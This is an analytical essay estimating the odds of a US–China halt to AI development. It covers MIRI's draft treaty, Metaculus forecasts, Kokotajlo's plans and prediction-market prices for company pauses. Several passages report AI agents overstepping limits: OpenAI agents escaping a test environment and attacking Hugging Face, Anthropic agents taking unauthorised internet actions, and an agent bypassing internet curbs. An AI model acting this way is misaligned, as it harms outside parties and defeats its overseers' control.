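# Estimating the Probability of a Global Halt to AI Development

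## What exactly is being estimated, and why does the number matter?

A global halt to AI development is a binding, verified stop to the development of more capable AI that covers at least the United States and China, the two countries that lead the field. It has never happened. Its advocates fear superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and they doubt that researchers will solve alignment before somebody builds it. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, reliably enough to be safe. Opponents argue that a halt would give up large benefits or hand the lead to whichever country cheated. Many people on both sides add that governments will never agree to a halt, a forecast that implies at least a rough probability.

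The probability means little until the forecaster specifies the event. People commonly use "pause" to mean at least five different events, one of which has already happened.

### Five events that share a name

A *company pause* is a temporary stop to some training or release that a developer imposes on itself. Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, imposed such pauses in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it whenever it wants, and its competitors don't have to follow.

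A *national moratorium* is a law under which one government stops companies in its own territory from developing AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced such a bill in the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written its rules. People who evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Because the law would not apply in China, the sponsors also want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls.

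A *signed treaty* is a text that representatives of both governments have signed. A *treaty in force* binds those governments, and it usually has to be ratified first, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The gap between signing and entry into force can last decades. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and it has still not entered into force.

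The final possibility is a *verified halt that lasts*, in which training stops, each side can check the other, and neither side cheats or leaves. A treaty in force does not guarantee this. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without an inspection system, and the Soviet Union, which had ratified it, ran a large secret weapons programme for years afterwards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that agreements with authoritarian governments must deal with secret non-compliance, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports.

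If one event cannot happen without another, it cannot be the likelier of the two, because every future that contains the halt also contains whatever the halt required. In symbols:

P(lasting halt) = P(signed) × P(in force, given signed) × P(verified and lasting, given in force)

None of the factors can exceed 1, so each multiplication either lowers the product or leaves it unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 10% chance to a signature by 2035, 50% to entry into force after a signature, and 40% to a halt that then holds. The probability of a lasting halt is then 2%, a fifth of the probability of a signature. A published figure for "a US–China AI treaty" is therefore an upper bound on the probability of a halt, and a loose one, because most imaginable AI treaties would not stop development. They might instead cover hotlines or weapons.

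A halt is at most about as likely as a treaty in force. The bound is approximate because a halt could come about in other ways. A president can bind the United States by executive agreement, without the Senate, and the two governments could in principle stop in parallel under their own laws and admit each other's inspectors without a treaty. A moratorium need not come before a treaty is signed, but a lasting halt requires both countries to stop their own companies, so it can be no more likely than an American moratorium or a Chinese one. A company pause is not part of this chain, because the US government could forbid a training run at a company that had never paused anything.

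### A halt on paper

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to end in catastrophe. Its Technical Governance Team published a full draft agreement in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft shows what governments would have to accept.

The parties are states, starting with the United States and China, and other countries join later. Each promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence and not to let anyone within its jurisdiction work towards it.

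The draft mainly halts large training runs, which it measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that chips perform. Any run above 10²² FLOP needs monitoring. Above 10²³ FLOP, developers may not do post-training, which is further training of an existing model, and above 10²⁴ they may not train at all. MIRI notes that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. The ceiling for new runs would thus be less than a tenth of what GPT-4 took, much stricter than a freeze at the present frontier. Because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods and chips. Narrow work such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation stays legal.

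The draft would verify compliance by tracking hardware, because chips are easier to find than software. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML builds. A new international body would track chips from the factory onwards. Anyone who owned a cluster larger than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to move it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory has about that much computing power. Training runs between the monitoring threshold and the ceiling would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Either government could demand a short-notice inspection, protect whistleblowers and use its own intelligence services. Against a state or group that kept trying to build superintelligence, the draft allows sanctions and, in extreme cases, targeted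 cyber or military strikes. A party may withdraw after giving twelve months' notice.

For a forecaster, the draft's details matter more than its aim. A government might endorse "no superintelligence" in a communiqué and still refuse to let a rival's inspectors into its most secret data centres, and the halt in this draft depends on those inspections.

The drafters grant that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. MIRI replies that this is often the case with a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and says that a near miss, a popular movement or a change of mind among policymakers could create that will. This is a fair point, but political will was also missing for the policies that were never adopted, which are less often written about. To know how much reassurance sudden reversals offer, one would also have to count the cases in which none came.

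### Degrees of belief, and how to score them

The probability of an event that can happen only once is a degree of belief. A forecaster who gives a halt a 5% chance would consider five cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the halt happens. Two forecasters can disagree without either making an arithmetic error, so they need ways to argue about their estimates.

Forecasters usually start with the *base rate*, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If it rained on 30 of the last 100 June days, the base rate of rain on a June day is 30%. The *reference class* is the set of past cases from which the forecaster takes that rate. June days with a falling barometer are a different reference class from all June days, and have a different base rate. Choosing a class is much harder for a halt to AI development. "Treaties that two great powers negotiated"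 and "profitable technologies that great powers gave up" are both defensible, and the base rate is surely higher in the first.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% will happen. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

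Neither measure is much use for judging a forecast of a single rare event. If no halt comes by the chosen date, a forecaster who said 2% scores 0.0004 and one who said 10% scores 0.01, and both scores look excellent. Readers have to judge the forecasters by their records on other questions and by their reasons.

### Why the number matters

People who worry about AI can spend their limited money, time and political credit on getting a halt or on solving alignment. Call the probability of a halt *h* and the probability of solving alignment in time without one *a*. If a halt would itself avert the disaster, the chance that things go well is *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a*. One extra point on *h* is then worth (1 − *a*) points of safety, and one extra point on *a* is worth (1 − *h*). Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both put *h* at 5%. The optimist, with *a* at 80%, gains 0.2 points of safety from each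 point on *h* and 0.95 from each point on *a*, so she should campaign for a halt only if the same effort would raise *h* nearly five times as much as *a*. The pessimist, with *a* at 10%, gains 0.9 from each point on *h* and 0.95 from each point on *a*, so he should campaign if the two are about equally easy to raise. The formula also shows that a small *h* is not by itself a reason against campaigning. A low number discourages campaigners because they assume effort will not raise it, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

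The public debate follows these lines. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He says he believes that developers can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He recommends legislation and slower progress, as he had in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). MIRI starts from a very low *a*, so it drafts a treaty despite a low *h*. The mathematician Olle Häggström shares that conclusion. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, whose driver needs to stop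 but proposes only to slow down a little. Amodei considers a halt undesirable because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first and because a halt would forgo AI's benefits. The formula above ignores both reasons, so this part of the disagreement is not about probabilities. His claim that a halt is infeasible is a forecast, but he attaches no number to it. Because he heads a frontier developer and legislators listen to him, the forecast may also make a halt less likely.

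### The political position in early December 2026

President Trump and President Xi met at the White House in late September and agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The two presidents also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The White House gave no starting date for it, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks these agreements may be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

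MIRI's staged path to a treaty includes a secure channel between officials in its second stage. In that stage the two governments also notify each other before major training runs, and in the first stage each tracks the AI hardware in its own country. The reported terms include neither the notifications nor the hardware tracking.

According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to a developer. These evaluators can examine a training run, but their presence doesn't limit how capable a model the company may train.

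The US and China held more talks in November and reached one new understanding. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would let the two sides compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. He added that the agreement did not affect the competition for AI supremacy. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control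 of military SI*.

On the day of the meeting, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same day in which Trump said that both leaders want regulations. These statements are hard to reconcile, but the speech is the better guide to policy because it was prepared. Xi has called for international cooperation and for open-source AI that poorer countries can use, which is a plan to spread the technology.

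Sanders intends to revive his bill when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, but a moratorium would still need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. A treaty would need a president willing to negotiate it. Unless Trump changes his mind, the United States is very unlikely to sign on to a halt before January 2029. Trump and Xi are next expected to meet at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

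## What odds have forecasters given to an AI treaty or halt?

Published odds on an AI agreement between the United States and China run from under 10% to about 70%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions' wording and deadlines. Most of the figures come from Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probabilities for future events and earn scores once the outcomes are known. None of the Metaculus questions below concerns a global halt, though one comes fairly close.

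### Two questions that differ by a few words

Metaculus forecasters have answered two questions about a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be signed* covers the chance that the United States and China will both have signed such a treaty before 2030, 2035 and 2040. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* covers the chance that both countries will be bound by one in those years, which requires more than a signature.

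The table shows the forecasts for both questions from late 2024 to October 2025, when they appeared together on *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus page that collects questions about AI. It also includes three other Metaculus questions for comparison: *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety be established*, and one about limits on frontier AI.

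| Date of figure | Wording | Forecasters | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | "party to any AI regulation treaty" | – | 20% (2030), 30% (2035), 37% (2040) | Metaculus |
| Jan 2025 | "signed by the US and China before" | 19 | 35% (2030), 59% (2035), 71% (2040) | Metaculus |
| Jul 2025 | "party to any AI regulation treaty" | – | 19% (2030), 30% (2035), 40% (2040) | Metaculus |
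| Aug 2025 | "party to any AI regulation treaty" | – | 17% (2030), 26% (2035), 36% (2040) | Metaculus |
| Oct 2025 | "party to any AI regulation treaty" | 22 | 16% (2030), 25% (2035) | Metaculus |
| Oct 2025 | "signed by the US and China before" | 26 | 26% (2030), 40% (2035), 50% (2040) | Metaculus |
| Oct 2025 | US signs a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems before 2031" | 48 | 5% | Metaculus |
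| Jun 2026 | "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" | 144 | 9% | Metaculus |
| Jul 2026 | "new international organization focused on AI safety", with at least three G7 members, before 2029 | 86 | 35% | Metaculus |

In early 2025, forecasters gave a 59% chance that a treaty would be signed by 2035 and a 30% chance that both countries would be party to one in 2035. The gap is partly because signing a treaty does not always make a country party to it, and partly because few people answered.

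The legal part can be estimated from past nuclear treaties. Between 1972 and 2010 the United States signed nine main nuclear arms treaties with the Soviet Union or Russia. Five took effect within four years, two on underground nuclear explosions took 14 and 16 years, and SALT II and START II never took effect. If an AI treaty fared like these, it would have a 5/9 (about 56%) chance of taking effect within four years of signature. Multiplying the January 2025 figure by 5/9 gives 59% × 5/9 ≈ 33%, close to the forecasters' 30%. The same calculation for October 2025 gives 40% × 5/9 ≈ 22%, against their 25%. By this estimate, the legal part can explain roughly 26 of the 29 points in early 2025 and all 15 points of the later gap.

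This calculation leaves out at least two things. A treaty signed in 2034 would have only a year to take effect by 2035, which should widen the gap. Countries also leave treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, and both were among the five that took effect quickly. A treaty that never takes effect, or that a country later leaves, still counts as "signed", while "party to", read literally, requires the treaty to bind both countries in the year named.

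The odds of a treaty also depend on what "treaty" means. In American constitutional usage, it means an agreement that goes to the Senate. In international law, it covers almost any written, binding agreement between states, including one that a president concludes alone. Jeremie Harris is a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which assessed catastrophic AI risks for the US government in 2024. He told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a treaty is a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it, which is the American meaning. He expects Trump and Xi to deal with each other directly after a disaster. Someone who shares his view should put the odds of the US becoming party to a treaty near zero under the American meaning, but could put them much higher under the international one. An executive agreement would also remove most of the gap between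 signing and being bound.

### What a crowd of 19 can tell anyone

Metaculus displays the median of the crowd's forecasts, which is the middle one when they are ranked from lowest to highest. It gives recent forecasts more weight because older ones may not reflect the latest news. It has also published a second aggregate that gives more weight to people with better records. This aggregate is then moved away from 50% to offset common biases in human judgment, a step forecasters call extremising.

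A single extreme forecast has little effect on a median, since an answer of 99% moves it no more than an answer just above it. But a median gives no extra weight to expertise, such as experience negotiating arms treaties, and when there are few forecasters it depends heavily on who takes part. Between January and October 2025, the number of forecasters on the "signed" question rose from 19 to 26. If all seven newcomers gave low numbers, the median would have dropped to between the sixth- and seventh-lowest of the original forecasts, even if none of the original 19 forecasters had changed their minds. The time weighting would have lowered it further.

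The "signed" figure for 2035 fell from 59% to 40%, about a third. Over a slightly longer period, the "party to" figure fell from 30% to 25%, a sixth. News could have lowered both. In February 2025, for example, the Trump administration refused to sign even the non-binding statement of the AI summit in Paris. If this and similar news cut both figures by a sixth, "signed" would have fallen to about 49%. The other nine points probably came from changes in who was forecasting, although people who answered the "signed" question may also have reacted more strongly to the same events.

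Suppose that individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The median of n forecasts then has a standard error (typical sampling error) of roughly 1.25 × 25 / √n, which is 7 points for 19 forecasters. The difference between the medians of two separate groups of 19 has a standard error of about 10 points. The 29-point gap in early 2025 is three times that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Chance would produce a gap at least as large as October's 15 points about one time in seven. With this much noise, the close match with the nuclear treaties, within three points both times, is partly luck.

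Another Metaculus question had even fewer forecasters. Eleven people gave separate forecasts of a US–China AI treaty for the cases where the US did and did not ban TikTok or force its sale. Metaculus recorded a 1% chance of a treaty if the ban or sale went ahead and 5% if it did not. The ban or sale counted as having happened, no treaty followed, and Metaculus annulled the other half of the question. With only eleven forecasters, the four-point gap can't support a theory that trade disputes spoil cooperation on AI.

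The part of the "party to" question about 2025 has resolved as no. Forecasters had put the chance of a yes at 1%, so this result is no evidence of their skill. Metaculus opened the question in March 2024, and the remaining parts will stay open for up to 13 more years.

### The nearest question to a halt

The two treaty questions set a very low bar. A treaty that required both countries to report large training runs would "monitor" AI development without stopping any of it. The treaty also does not need to be bilateral, so a broad United Nations convention might qualify if both countries joined. The 40% for a signature by 2035 is therefore a very loose upper bound on the probability that a treaty halts AI development by then.

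In June 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance to an agreement between the United States and China to limit frontier AI development before 2029. This question, which 144 people answered, is closer to a halt than the treaty questions are. The 26% chance on the "signed" question covers October 2025 to the end of 2029, a little over four years, and corresponds to a steady rate of about 7% a year (−ln(0.74) / 4.2 = 0.072). At that rate, the chance of a signature over the two and a half years that the 9% covers is about 16%. So the chance falls by nearly half when the agreement has to limit development, though eight more months without a treaty may account for part of the drop.

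A limit is still a weaker demand than a halt, since even a cap on training runs set well above anything companies planned would count as a limit. A halt before 2029 would nearly always come with an agreement of this kind, so people who give the agreement a 9% chance should give a halt less, probably much less.

Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, less than three weeks after the deadline, so in practice the question was whether he would make a deal with Xi. The forecast is a poor guide to the 2030s, when another president will be in office, and it would be a mistake to extend its rate beyond 2029. The figure also predates the autumn summits and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident channel and the dialogue might have raised the figure, and Trump's Shenzhen speech might have lowered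 it again.

The other comparison questions also fit the idea that wording drives the numbers, since forecasters give a third or more when they are free to imagine a modest version of the event. They gave 5% to the United States signing a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which is a specific prohibition on one kind of weapon. They gave 35% to a new international AI safety organisation with at least three members of the G7, a group of rich democracies. That organisation could exist without the United States, and China is not in the G7. Metaculus lists American opposition among the main considerations that lower the odds, and an AI disaster that forces governments to cooperate among those that raise them.

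On the same page as the 9% forecast, 106 people gave a 39.9% chance that the United States would restrict computing capacity before 2050. The higher figure makes sense because the deadline is 21 years later and a national limit needs only one government.

### What the proponents of a deal think of its chances

People who write about a halt seldom give a number. The clearest exception is the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month forecast in which companies automate AI research and soon build superintelligence. But the group calls its next scenario, *AI 2040*, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, a verified agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

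In an interview with the legal publication Lawfare, Kokotajlo described five plans that the president who takes office in 2029 can choose from. Plan D, the default, is to race at full speed. Under Plan C, the United States slows down by a few months, using part of a lead over China that he puts at about six months. Plan B adds action to slow China against its will, from strict export controls to sabotage and, at the extreme, military strikes. Plan A is a deal with China, and Plan S is to "shut it all down". The letters build on an earlier scheme by Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of *AI 2040*, that ranked plans by how much political will each would need.

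A successful Plan A includes a halt, but only several years after the signing. Companies at first keep training more capable models, while new AI research moves to data centres where inspectors from both countries can watch and where everything about training becomes public. The two countries agree not to let AI systems automate AI research at full speed. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at the level of top human experts, and the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Plan S is closer to a halt from the start.

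*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo recorded in late July 2026, reports that he and his co-authors give Plan A, a deal with China, "or something like it", a probability of 5–20%. On 3 August the Lawfare host, Kevin Frazier, read out revised odds, which Kokotajlo did not dispute. By those figures, after the Hugging Face incident he had raised Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered Plan D, the default of an unrestrained race, from 30% to 20%. The incident therefore reduced his odds of a race by much more than it raised his odds of a deal, and the other seven points must have gone to Plans B, C and S or to something off the list.

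Kokotajlo attributes the fall in Plan D's odds to a petition, signed by about 1,000 employees of AI companies, asking that governments be able to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally. OpenAI and Anthropic had received it well, and he found this "really encouraging". It is less clear why the estimate is 18% rather than 8% or 28%. The group's method, which it calls scenario scrutiny, is to write a plan out year by year and see where it breaks. This is a good way to discover that a plan can't work but a poor way to estimate how likely it is, because each added detail makes the story more vivid and the whole sequence less probable. The group also wants Plan A to happen, which is a reason to suspect that its odds are too high. However, Kokotajlo is not generally optimistic. He does not expect researchers to solve alignment in time, and he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe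 even if governments adopt Plan A.

Kokotajlo thinks there is a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. In the Plan A scenario, a president who takes office in January 2029 makes the deal. If a deal is only useful before that automation, and if Trump does not make one, then Plan A is possible in only about half of Kokotajlo's futures. To reach 18% overall, he needs a probability of about 36% within that half. That is high for a treaty-like agreement between rivals in a new president's first years. His estimate is easier to defend if he thinks that Trump may strike the deal, or that governments could still stop in the months between automated research and superintelligence.

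Kokotajlo has changed his mind since *AI 2040*, in which little of importance happens in the United States before the agreement with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that there is demand for domestic rules whatever China does, that a working American system would make a deal easier to reach, and that Chinese developers rely so heavily on American progress that slowing it would slow them too. If he is right, the odds of a halt depend more on Congress and less on summits than the treaty questions suggest. The usual objection is that Congress won't restrain American companies until it knows that China will restrain its own. Kokotajlo considers this objection politically unrealistic, and no forecasting question yet tests which view is right.

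### Automated forecasters

Nobody appears to have published an automated forecast of a halt to AI development, although anyone has been able to get forecasts from software since about 2025. An automated forecaster is a language model, often with tools for searching the news and combining several attempts, that returns a probability for whatever question the user types. Metaculus's director of product, Sylvain Chevalier, demonstrated the company's forecaster, Autocast, in a livestream with the commentator Richard Hanania. According to Hanania, they tried it on the chance of a war between the United States and China and on whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. They did not ask about a halt.

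An AI forecaster's answer would be worth having, partly because these systems have improved so much. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, ranks specialised AI forecasters level with or ahead of the best humans on ordinary questions, and general-purpose models about six months behind. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that the share of questions a forecaster gets right depends on how hard the questions were, so one can only compare forecasters with each other. Ranking first on questions that resolve within months does not show that a system can judge the politics of 2035 well.

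The best use of a forecasting system for estimating the odds of a halt may be to ask it five versions of the question on the same afternoon. These could ask whether a treaty will be signed, whether countries will become party to one, whether there will be an agreement to limit AI development, whether there will be a verified halt, and whether there will be a halt that lasts ten years. Different crowds answered the Metaculus questions at different times, so nobody can tell exactly how much of the gap between their forecasts came from the wording. With a single forecaster, only the wording would change. It would also be easy to check whether the system gave a lasting halt a lower probability than a signature, as it must. The system should not have access to the Metaculus values, because it might copy them.

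The questions that matter most to campaigners are conditional, such as how likely a halt would be if an AI system caused a blackout that killed thousands of people. About a year before the Astral Codex Ten article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's specialists expect gradual improvement but still rate AI forecasters below the top superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments, on conditional questions. They are working on a benchmark that should measure the gap more precisely within a few months.

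## What do prediction markets say, and can they price a halt?

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts on future events. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest, use real money, and Manifold uses a play currency called mana. Metaculus is not a market, because nobody trades there. There does not appear to be a real-money contract on a global halt. The closest ones are about company pauses, and because companies did pause in 2026, we can compare the prices with what happened.

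### How a price becomes a probability

A standard contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose the contract costs 10 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 15% expects to get back 15 cents, so she buys, while a trader who puts it at 5% sells. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, and the price settles where the two roughly balance. The price in cents is then an estimate of the probability in per cent.

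Each "yes" has a matching "no", which pays a dollar if the event does not happen. The two prices must add up to about a dollar, since anyone who could buy both for 95 cents would make a guaranteed profit of five cents.

Unlike a median forecast, a market price gives more weight to people who stake more. Supporters of prediction markets see this as an advantage because people who know more have a reason to bet more, and bad forecasters run out of money. But a price equals a probability only if traders don't mind waiting for their money, enough of them take part, they agree on what the contract covers, and a dollar is worth as much to them whether or not the event happens. A contract on a company pause within a few months may have too few traders or unclear wording. For a halt in the 2030s, all four conditions are doubtful.

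### A company pause on four platforms

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) is a forecasting question about whether any of the three companies would announce a pause of "all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons" before 2026. In 2025 the median of its 85 forecasters was 2.5%, and the middle half of them lay between 1% and 5%. Manifold copied the question as *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* and promised to settle it the same way. Manifold's price was 12% when 57 people had traded about 9,200 mana, and 4% when 59 people had traded about 14,000. The rules were identical, so wording cannot explain the difference between 12% and 2.5%. Some of it may be timing, since an earlier forecast leaves more months for a pause. But Manifold's price is imprecise if fewer than 5,000 mana of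 trades can cut it by two-thirds. None of the three companies announced such a pause by the deadline.

Under the rules in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, the contract pays if, before 2027, any of xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model" or "any other AI research, for safety reasons". The rules set no minimum size or length. Metaculus also accepted a pause of any length, but it had to cover every run above some size, so Kalshi's event was far easier to bring about. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026), a page on a site that collects prediction-market data, gave the price as 10% on 3 June 2026. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, which lists the same contract in a cryptocurrency wallet, showed 13%.

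Even 13% looks low if the rule is read literally, because AI companies surely stop an experiment now and then because it looks unsafe. Most of those decisions never become public, so traders were probably betting on whether a company would announce a pause prominent enough for *The New York Times*, which Kalshi names as its source for verifying the outcome.

Eleven weeks after the 10% reading, a company had done so. In August OpenAI paused work that it had concluded could pose critical cybersecurity risks (International Business Times, *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents*, 2026). On 18 August it said it had stopped part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. Two weeks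 later Anthropic announced a partial pause of its own reinforcement learning, after agents in its test environments had taken unauthorised actions on the internet (Nolan, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails (Mills and Sabin, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). In late September OpenAI went further and paused any training in which its most capable models use tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

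The August pause was enough for a "yes" under the plain wording of Kalshi's rule, which also brings the expiry date forward once a qualifying event occurs. Someone who paid 10 cents for a "yes" contract in June should therefore have collected a dollar. But Kalshi does not appear to have publicised a settlement, and news reports on the pauses don't mention the contract. Kalshi's staff could argue that two weeks without some kinds of reinforcement learning is an adjustment to training and not a pause in it, though that would be a strained reading of a rule that covers "any model" and "any other AI research".

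On 10 October, Polymarket traders put the chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month at 40%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). If pauses came at a steady rate, a 40% chance in three weeks would mean nearly nine a year (−ln(0.6) × 365 / 21 ≈ 8.9). Traders therefore either expected something specific that month or thought that a small interruption would count. 24/7 Wall St. argued that investors could not ignore the number because the bettors had real money at risk, but did not report how much.

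No outlet seems to have reported how the contract ended. The pause that best fits it is Anthropic's delay of its next model, which came to light on 30 November, a month too late, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company had moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the move, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). A trader who correctly predicted in October that Anthropic would soon slow down would probably have lost the bet, unless the company announced another pause that month.

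The November delay also shows how much depends on the definition. Anthropic continues research on a smaller scale, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. This is closer than the August pauses to what the Metaculus question described, because the largest run is delayed while smaller ones continue, although Amodei named no size above which training must stop. A sceptic could say a company can't pause a run it hasn't started. Another Manifold question, on a safety pause before 2027, avoids that dispute by also accepting delayed product releases and cuts to research spending.

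### What the pauses imply about a halt

The 10% price in June and the 40% price in October belong to different contracts, and neither contract required a government to do anything, as a halt would. The rise therefore doesn't show that a halt became more likely. The only market price that bears on a halt is on Manifold, where bettors using play money put the chance of an international training pause being in effect on 1 January 2028 at 5%.

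The pauses might still indirectly raise the odds of a halt by making stopping seem normal and showing governments that a developer survives it. Or they might lower the odds by persuading legislators that companies will restrain themselves without a law. None of these contracts can separate the two effects.

The fact that an event priced at 10% happened also doesn't prove much, since one in ten such events should. The abrupt change in the odds is more informative. Traders had no way of knowing in June about the July attack on Hugging Face. The price of a halt could likewise stay low until shortly before governments acted, and be reasonable the whole time.

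### Money that has to wait

Suppose that a halt has a 1% chance of happening within three years, and that a contract on it settles at the end of the third year. A "no" share pays a dollar if there is no halt, so its expected payout is 99 cents. But the buyer must wait three years for the money, which could earn 4% a year in a safe investment, so "no" is worth at most 0.99 / 1.04³, or about 88 cents, to her today. If nobody will pay more than that, "yes" can stay near 12 cents, twelve times the true probability, and no trader has a reason to correct it.

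A buyer of "yes" also has to wait, so she won't pay more than 0.01 / 1.04³, or 0.9 cents. Between 0.9 and 12 cents, neither side can make money by trading. The table gives this range in cents for other probabilities and waiting times, at the same 4% rate.

| True probability | Settles in 1 year | Settles in 3 years | Settles in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1–5 | 1–12 | 1–33 |
| 5% | 5–9 | 4–16 | 3–36 |
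| 10% | 10–13 | 9–20 | 7–39 |

A ten-year contract on a halt that traded at 20 cents would be consistent with any probability from zero to about 30%. A real price carries a little more information, because people who disagree about the odds will trade even within that range. But the range is so wide that a ten-year price quoted as a probability may mostly reflect the interest traders give up while their money is tied up.

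The company-pause contracts are too short for the wait for payout to affect their prices much. At 4% interest, a seven-month wait could raise the price of a contract with a true probability of 8% to 10 cents, which is what Kalshi's contract cost in June. Over three weeks, the wait adds about a fifth of a cent, so it explains almost none of Polymarket's 40%.

An exchange can remedy this by paying interest on open positions. If it pays 4% on the value of what traders hold, the buyer of "no" loses nothing by waiting and will pay up to 99 cents again. Kalshi began paying interest on positions as well as idle cash in 2024. Polymarket followed in 2025 with a 4% reward, but only on selected long-dated contracts. Manifold has at times lent traders part of their stakes back, which frees mana for other bets. Metaculus doesn't have this problem, because its forecasters stake nothing.

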